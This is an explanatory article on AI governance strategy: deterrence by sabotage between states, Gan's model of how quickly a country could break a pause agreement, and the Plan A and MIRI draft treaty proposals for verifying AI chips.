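Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might carry on, but expect the threat of sabotage to slow them still, because they would have to spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest kinds of research.

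An attacker also has to consider how its rival might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be even more dangerous. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states agree in advance on a series of increasingly serious steps, so that an early, limited step serves as a warning.

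Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tried to put a number on all this, taking America as the leader and China as the attacker. The estimate combines three probabilities:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, America backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

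Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. They are personal judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. It would be 51% if each were 80%, and about 13% if each were 50%.

The delay formulas provide a rough check on the second step. To set America's computing capacity back by six months of growth, China would have to destroy about 45% of it if the supply of chips shrank in proportion. If chip deliveries continued, China would have to destroy about 81% to keep America below its old capacity for six months. Few forms of limited sabotage could do that much damage, so 60% seems high unless China disrupted something that takes longer to replace than chips, or the threat itself led America to slow down.

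Some RAND researchers favour making AI projects harder to disrupt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making America's whole AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Spare sites, stored transformers and distributed backups would shorten the delay an attack causes, and so make a rival less tempted to strike first.

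MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. Barnett and Scher cite a nuclear precedent, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences that might have undermined deterrence. A government that most fears a surprise attack has good reason to prefer resilience, but one that most fears a rival's superintelligence may want data centres on both sides, including its own, to stay vulnerable.

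## How quickly a country could break a pause agreement

Countries that agreed to pause AI development would probably keep their chips, models and researchers, so any of them could start again quickly. In a model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, a country six months behind needs 12 months to secretly overtake a leader that has stopped. After a two-year pause, the same country needs less than six months, because both countries kept adding chips during the pause. If countries also dismantled their chips and chip factories, breaking out might take a decade or more.

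The 12-month figure is an assumption, and many of the model's other inputs are guesses too. But the model is a good explanation of why a pause can become harder to enforce even while everyone obeys it.

### From uranium to AI chips

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is the time a country needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The aim was to raise Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran rebuilt its stock. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

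The chips, model weights and research methods that a country already has shorten its breakout time, as a stock of enriched uranium does for a nuclear weapon. Uranium for power plants needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, but chips that serve customers can start training a new model the same day. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, would pass that limit in seven hours.

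AI breakout times are also harder to measure than nuclear ones. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and physicists know how much of it a bomb needs. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to build superintelligence, and the amount falls as methods improve.

### Why a six-month lag can take 12 months to close

In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader:

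*Follower's monthly progress = its own research + a fixed share of the remaining gap*

In symbols, with *L* and *B* for the leader's and follower's capability:

*dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × p(B) + δ × (L − B)*

Here *a* is the follower's initial research speed, *γ* is the growth of its research capacity as it adds chips, and *p(B)* is the boost its research gets from its own AI. The share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, *δ*, is 10.6%.

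Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

A simplified example, which leaves out growth in chips and the boost from AI, shows the effect. Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research covers 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.2% of whatever gap remains. At first the follower advances 16.6 units a month, so it is six months behind a leader moving at the same speed. If the leader stops, the follower still has 31 units to go after six months, and by then diffusion adds only about four units a month. It needs another six months to finish:

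*Catch-up time = ln(1 + δ × gap ÷ a) ÷ δ = 12 months*

Gan chose the values of *a* and *δ* to give this answer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes the target from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause, but they assume that the time needed to catch up equals the lag. If Chinese laboratories depend on diffusion as heavily as Gan assumes, catching up would take longer than that.

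### Why the time shrinks during a pause

In Gan's main example, both countries stop improving their models for 36 months but keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so each year computing power quadruples and research speed doubles. A follower that breaks the pause later therefore starts from the same model but takes less time to catch up.

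| Months into the pause | Time to overtake the leader | Monthly detection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 3.7% |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 4.4% |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 5.4% |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 6.7% |

The last column is calculated from the countries' payoffs. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors discover the breakout in time, the other country restarts its programme and both race. A country therefore gains nothing on average by breaking out once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.

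As the time to overtake falls, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of detection at 32%, which costs more. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher if it cooperates than if it races, so it won't spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 gives a detection rate of 5.6% a month, which is enough only while overtaking takes at least 6.89 months. The follower's time to overtake falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

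A 32% chance of discovery removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for, even at the start.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
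| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing as the leader | Never starts |
| Both do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Full-speed progress takes twice as long | Month 19.1 |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement holds for as long as the model applies. A breakout started after month 31.8 would not succeed before the 36-month pause ended.

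A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to overtake it, because the follower would rely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Halving the cost of monitoring would let a pause agreement between the two start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

### How far to trust the model

The last row of the table changes the assumption that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything. The AI Futures Project gave the 18-month figure "for the sake of example", and doubling it makes little difference to the date.

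The payoffs matter much more, and Gan says there is no evidence on how much countries value survival and control. In the main example, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the chance were 80%, as in the model's own simulation of a race, the leader would be too afraid to restart after a breakout, so its threat to restart would not deter one. Safety research during the pause would make the threat credible from month 6.1, and the agreement could then last until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe were 28%, the countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement would end almost immediately.

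The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. But the leader would still be the first to reach AI better than top experts, in month 39.6, even if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from. If what matters is reaching that level first, this follower has little to gain from breaking out.

Another weak point is Gan's assumption that the follower's own research runs at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing would support. That share seems low for China. A follower with an eighth of the leader's computing would do research at about 35% of the leader's speed. According to Gan's figures for similar cases, it would catch up in roughly eight months, and the agreement would end between month 2.5 and month 8.

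So the more reliable finding is that the time to respond keeps shrinking for as long as the countries add chips. Month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last.

### Plan A and the draft agreement

The two most detailed proposals for a pause both depend on breakout times. One is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 with the aim of delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 without the plan. The other proposal is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

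| | Plan A | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Deal in 2029, pause from 2035 to 2040 | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades |
| Limit on AI | Shared ceiling, rising to the level of top experts | No training runs above 10²⁴ operations |
| Existing chips | Moved to monitored data centres | The same, for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| New chips | Many more, under joint control | Allowed if inspectors can track them, with a possible cap |
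| Research | Open to inspection, with slower progress in algorithms | Ban on research towards superintelligence |

Gan presents the model as a test that Plan A must pass. Plan A would give both countries equally capable AI, so the closest case in the model is the one with two equal countries. In that case, a cheating country moves ahead at once, and how long the agreement lasts depends on how large a lead the cheater needs. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if the cheater needs a lead equal to 12 months of progress by a full-speed programme, but it never starts if six months' worth is enough.

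Plan A's pause lasts five years. If computing kept doubling every six months, then by the end of the pause a secret programme would need about two weeks to gain the 12-month lead. For the agreement to hold until then, monitoring would have to cost about a thirteenth of what Gan assumes.

Monitoring may well be cheap. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the initial equipment at under $10 billion and the increase in the cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1%. But Gan measures costs in units of national payoff, so it is unclear whether those figures are low enough.

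### Freezing chip production

In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks during a pause because its research capacity keeps growing. Freezing chip production would stop that growth. Halving the growth lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and stopping it would lengthen the catch-up time further and keep it constant throughout the pause.

Neither proposal requires a complete freeze on AI chip production. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would track each AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also cap yearly production to prevent a build-up that would shorten breakout times. Scher and colleagues would restrict sales of chipmaking tools more tightly than sales of chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a fab can keep making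 more. If tracking proved impossible, they suggest banning new AI chips.

A freeze leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a country could use these chips to break the agreement too quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if everyone dismantled their chips and the factories that make them. They reply that good verification and a real willingness to enforce the agreement should be enough, and that keeping the chips lets people go on using today's AI. Keeping the chips makes the agreement easier to accept, but it leaves governments much less time to respond if verification fails.

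### Finding and counting the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI needs it. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with over 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

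For smaller sites, governments would rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and whistleblowers. The draft agreement gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

Scher and colleagues propose putting inspectors inside the data centres to check what the chips are doing, and switching off any chips whose use the inspectors can't verify. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that better monitoring equipment could be ready in one or two years.

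### A hidden project

Plan A expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips and estimates that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. This is far longer than Gan's 12 months because Gan assumes the follower secretly runs its whole national programme, which would be hard to do if nearly all its chips were in monitored buildings.

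Gan's equation supports the longer estimate. A hidden project that had 1.5% of the leader's chips and used them all for research would need about 15 years to make the progress that takes 18 months at full speed. This assumes that the project can't get more chips and that nobody leaks better algorithms to it.

A hidden project would need much less time if it started with better AI. In the model, research goes ten times as fast with the most capable AI as with the AI that first automates software engineering. A project that started halfway between them would need less than four years with the same chips. *Additional research for Plan A*, by a member of the AI Futures Project, argues that the deal should start early because hidden projects become much more worrying once AI has automated coding. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before that happens.

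A small share of chips can also be a large number. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a hidden Chinese project might have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers them. That is more than five times the capacity of xAI's first data centre in Memphis. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips as well as the percentage.

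### An open breakout

A country could also expel the inspectors and use all its chips at once. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, calls the growing stock of computing under the plan "dry tinder", because companies could quickly switch it to AI research if the deal collapsed. Under Gan's formula, if computing had doubled every six months during a five-year pause, progress that originally took 18 months would take about one month.

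The AI Futures Project would deliberately add chips because it prefers AI to improve through more computing rather than better algorithms, which can spread to hidden projects in a way that chips can't. This makes a hidden breakout slower but an open one faster. To counter an open breakout, Kokotajlo suggests giving each country switches that can disable the other's new chips, or building data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of a world war.

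The alternative is to restrict chips and let algorithms improve. One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, and the AI Futures Project counts it among about five plans that compete with its own. A cap on chips would make any hidden ones a larger share of the total, so inspectors would have to find more of them. But a cap seems better for a long pause, because open breakouts become faster every year that the stock of chips grows.

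### A more efficient algorithm

Both proposals could fail if researchers found a way to train dangerous AI on a few chips. Another commenter on *AI 2040* thinks this is likely as long as researchers can freely share their ideas. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that researchers have rarely made breakthroughs that work with far less computing than the leading models use.

Scher and colleagues take the risk more seriously. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed for a given capability about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Even without such a jump, if the computing needed keeps falling threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about two after two years. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. They think restricting research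 is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but inspectors would find it much harder to check what those people work on than to count chips in a data centre.
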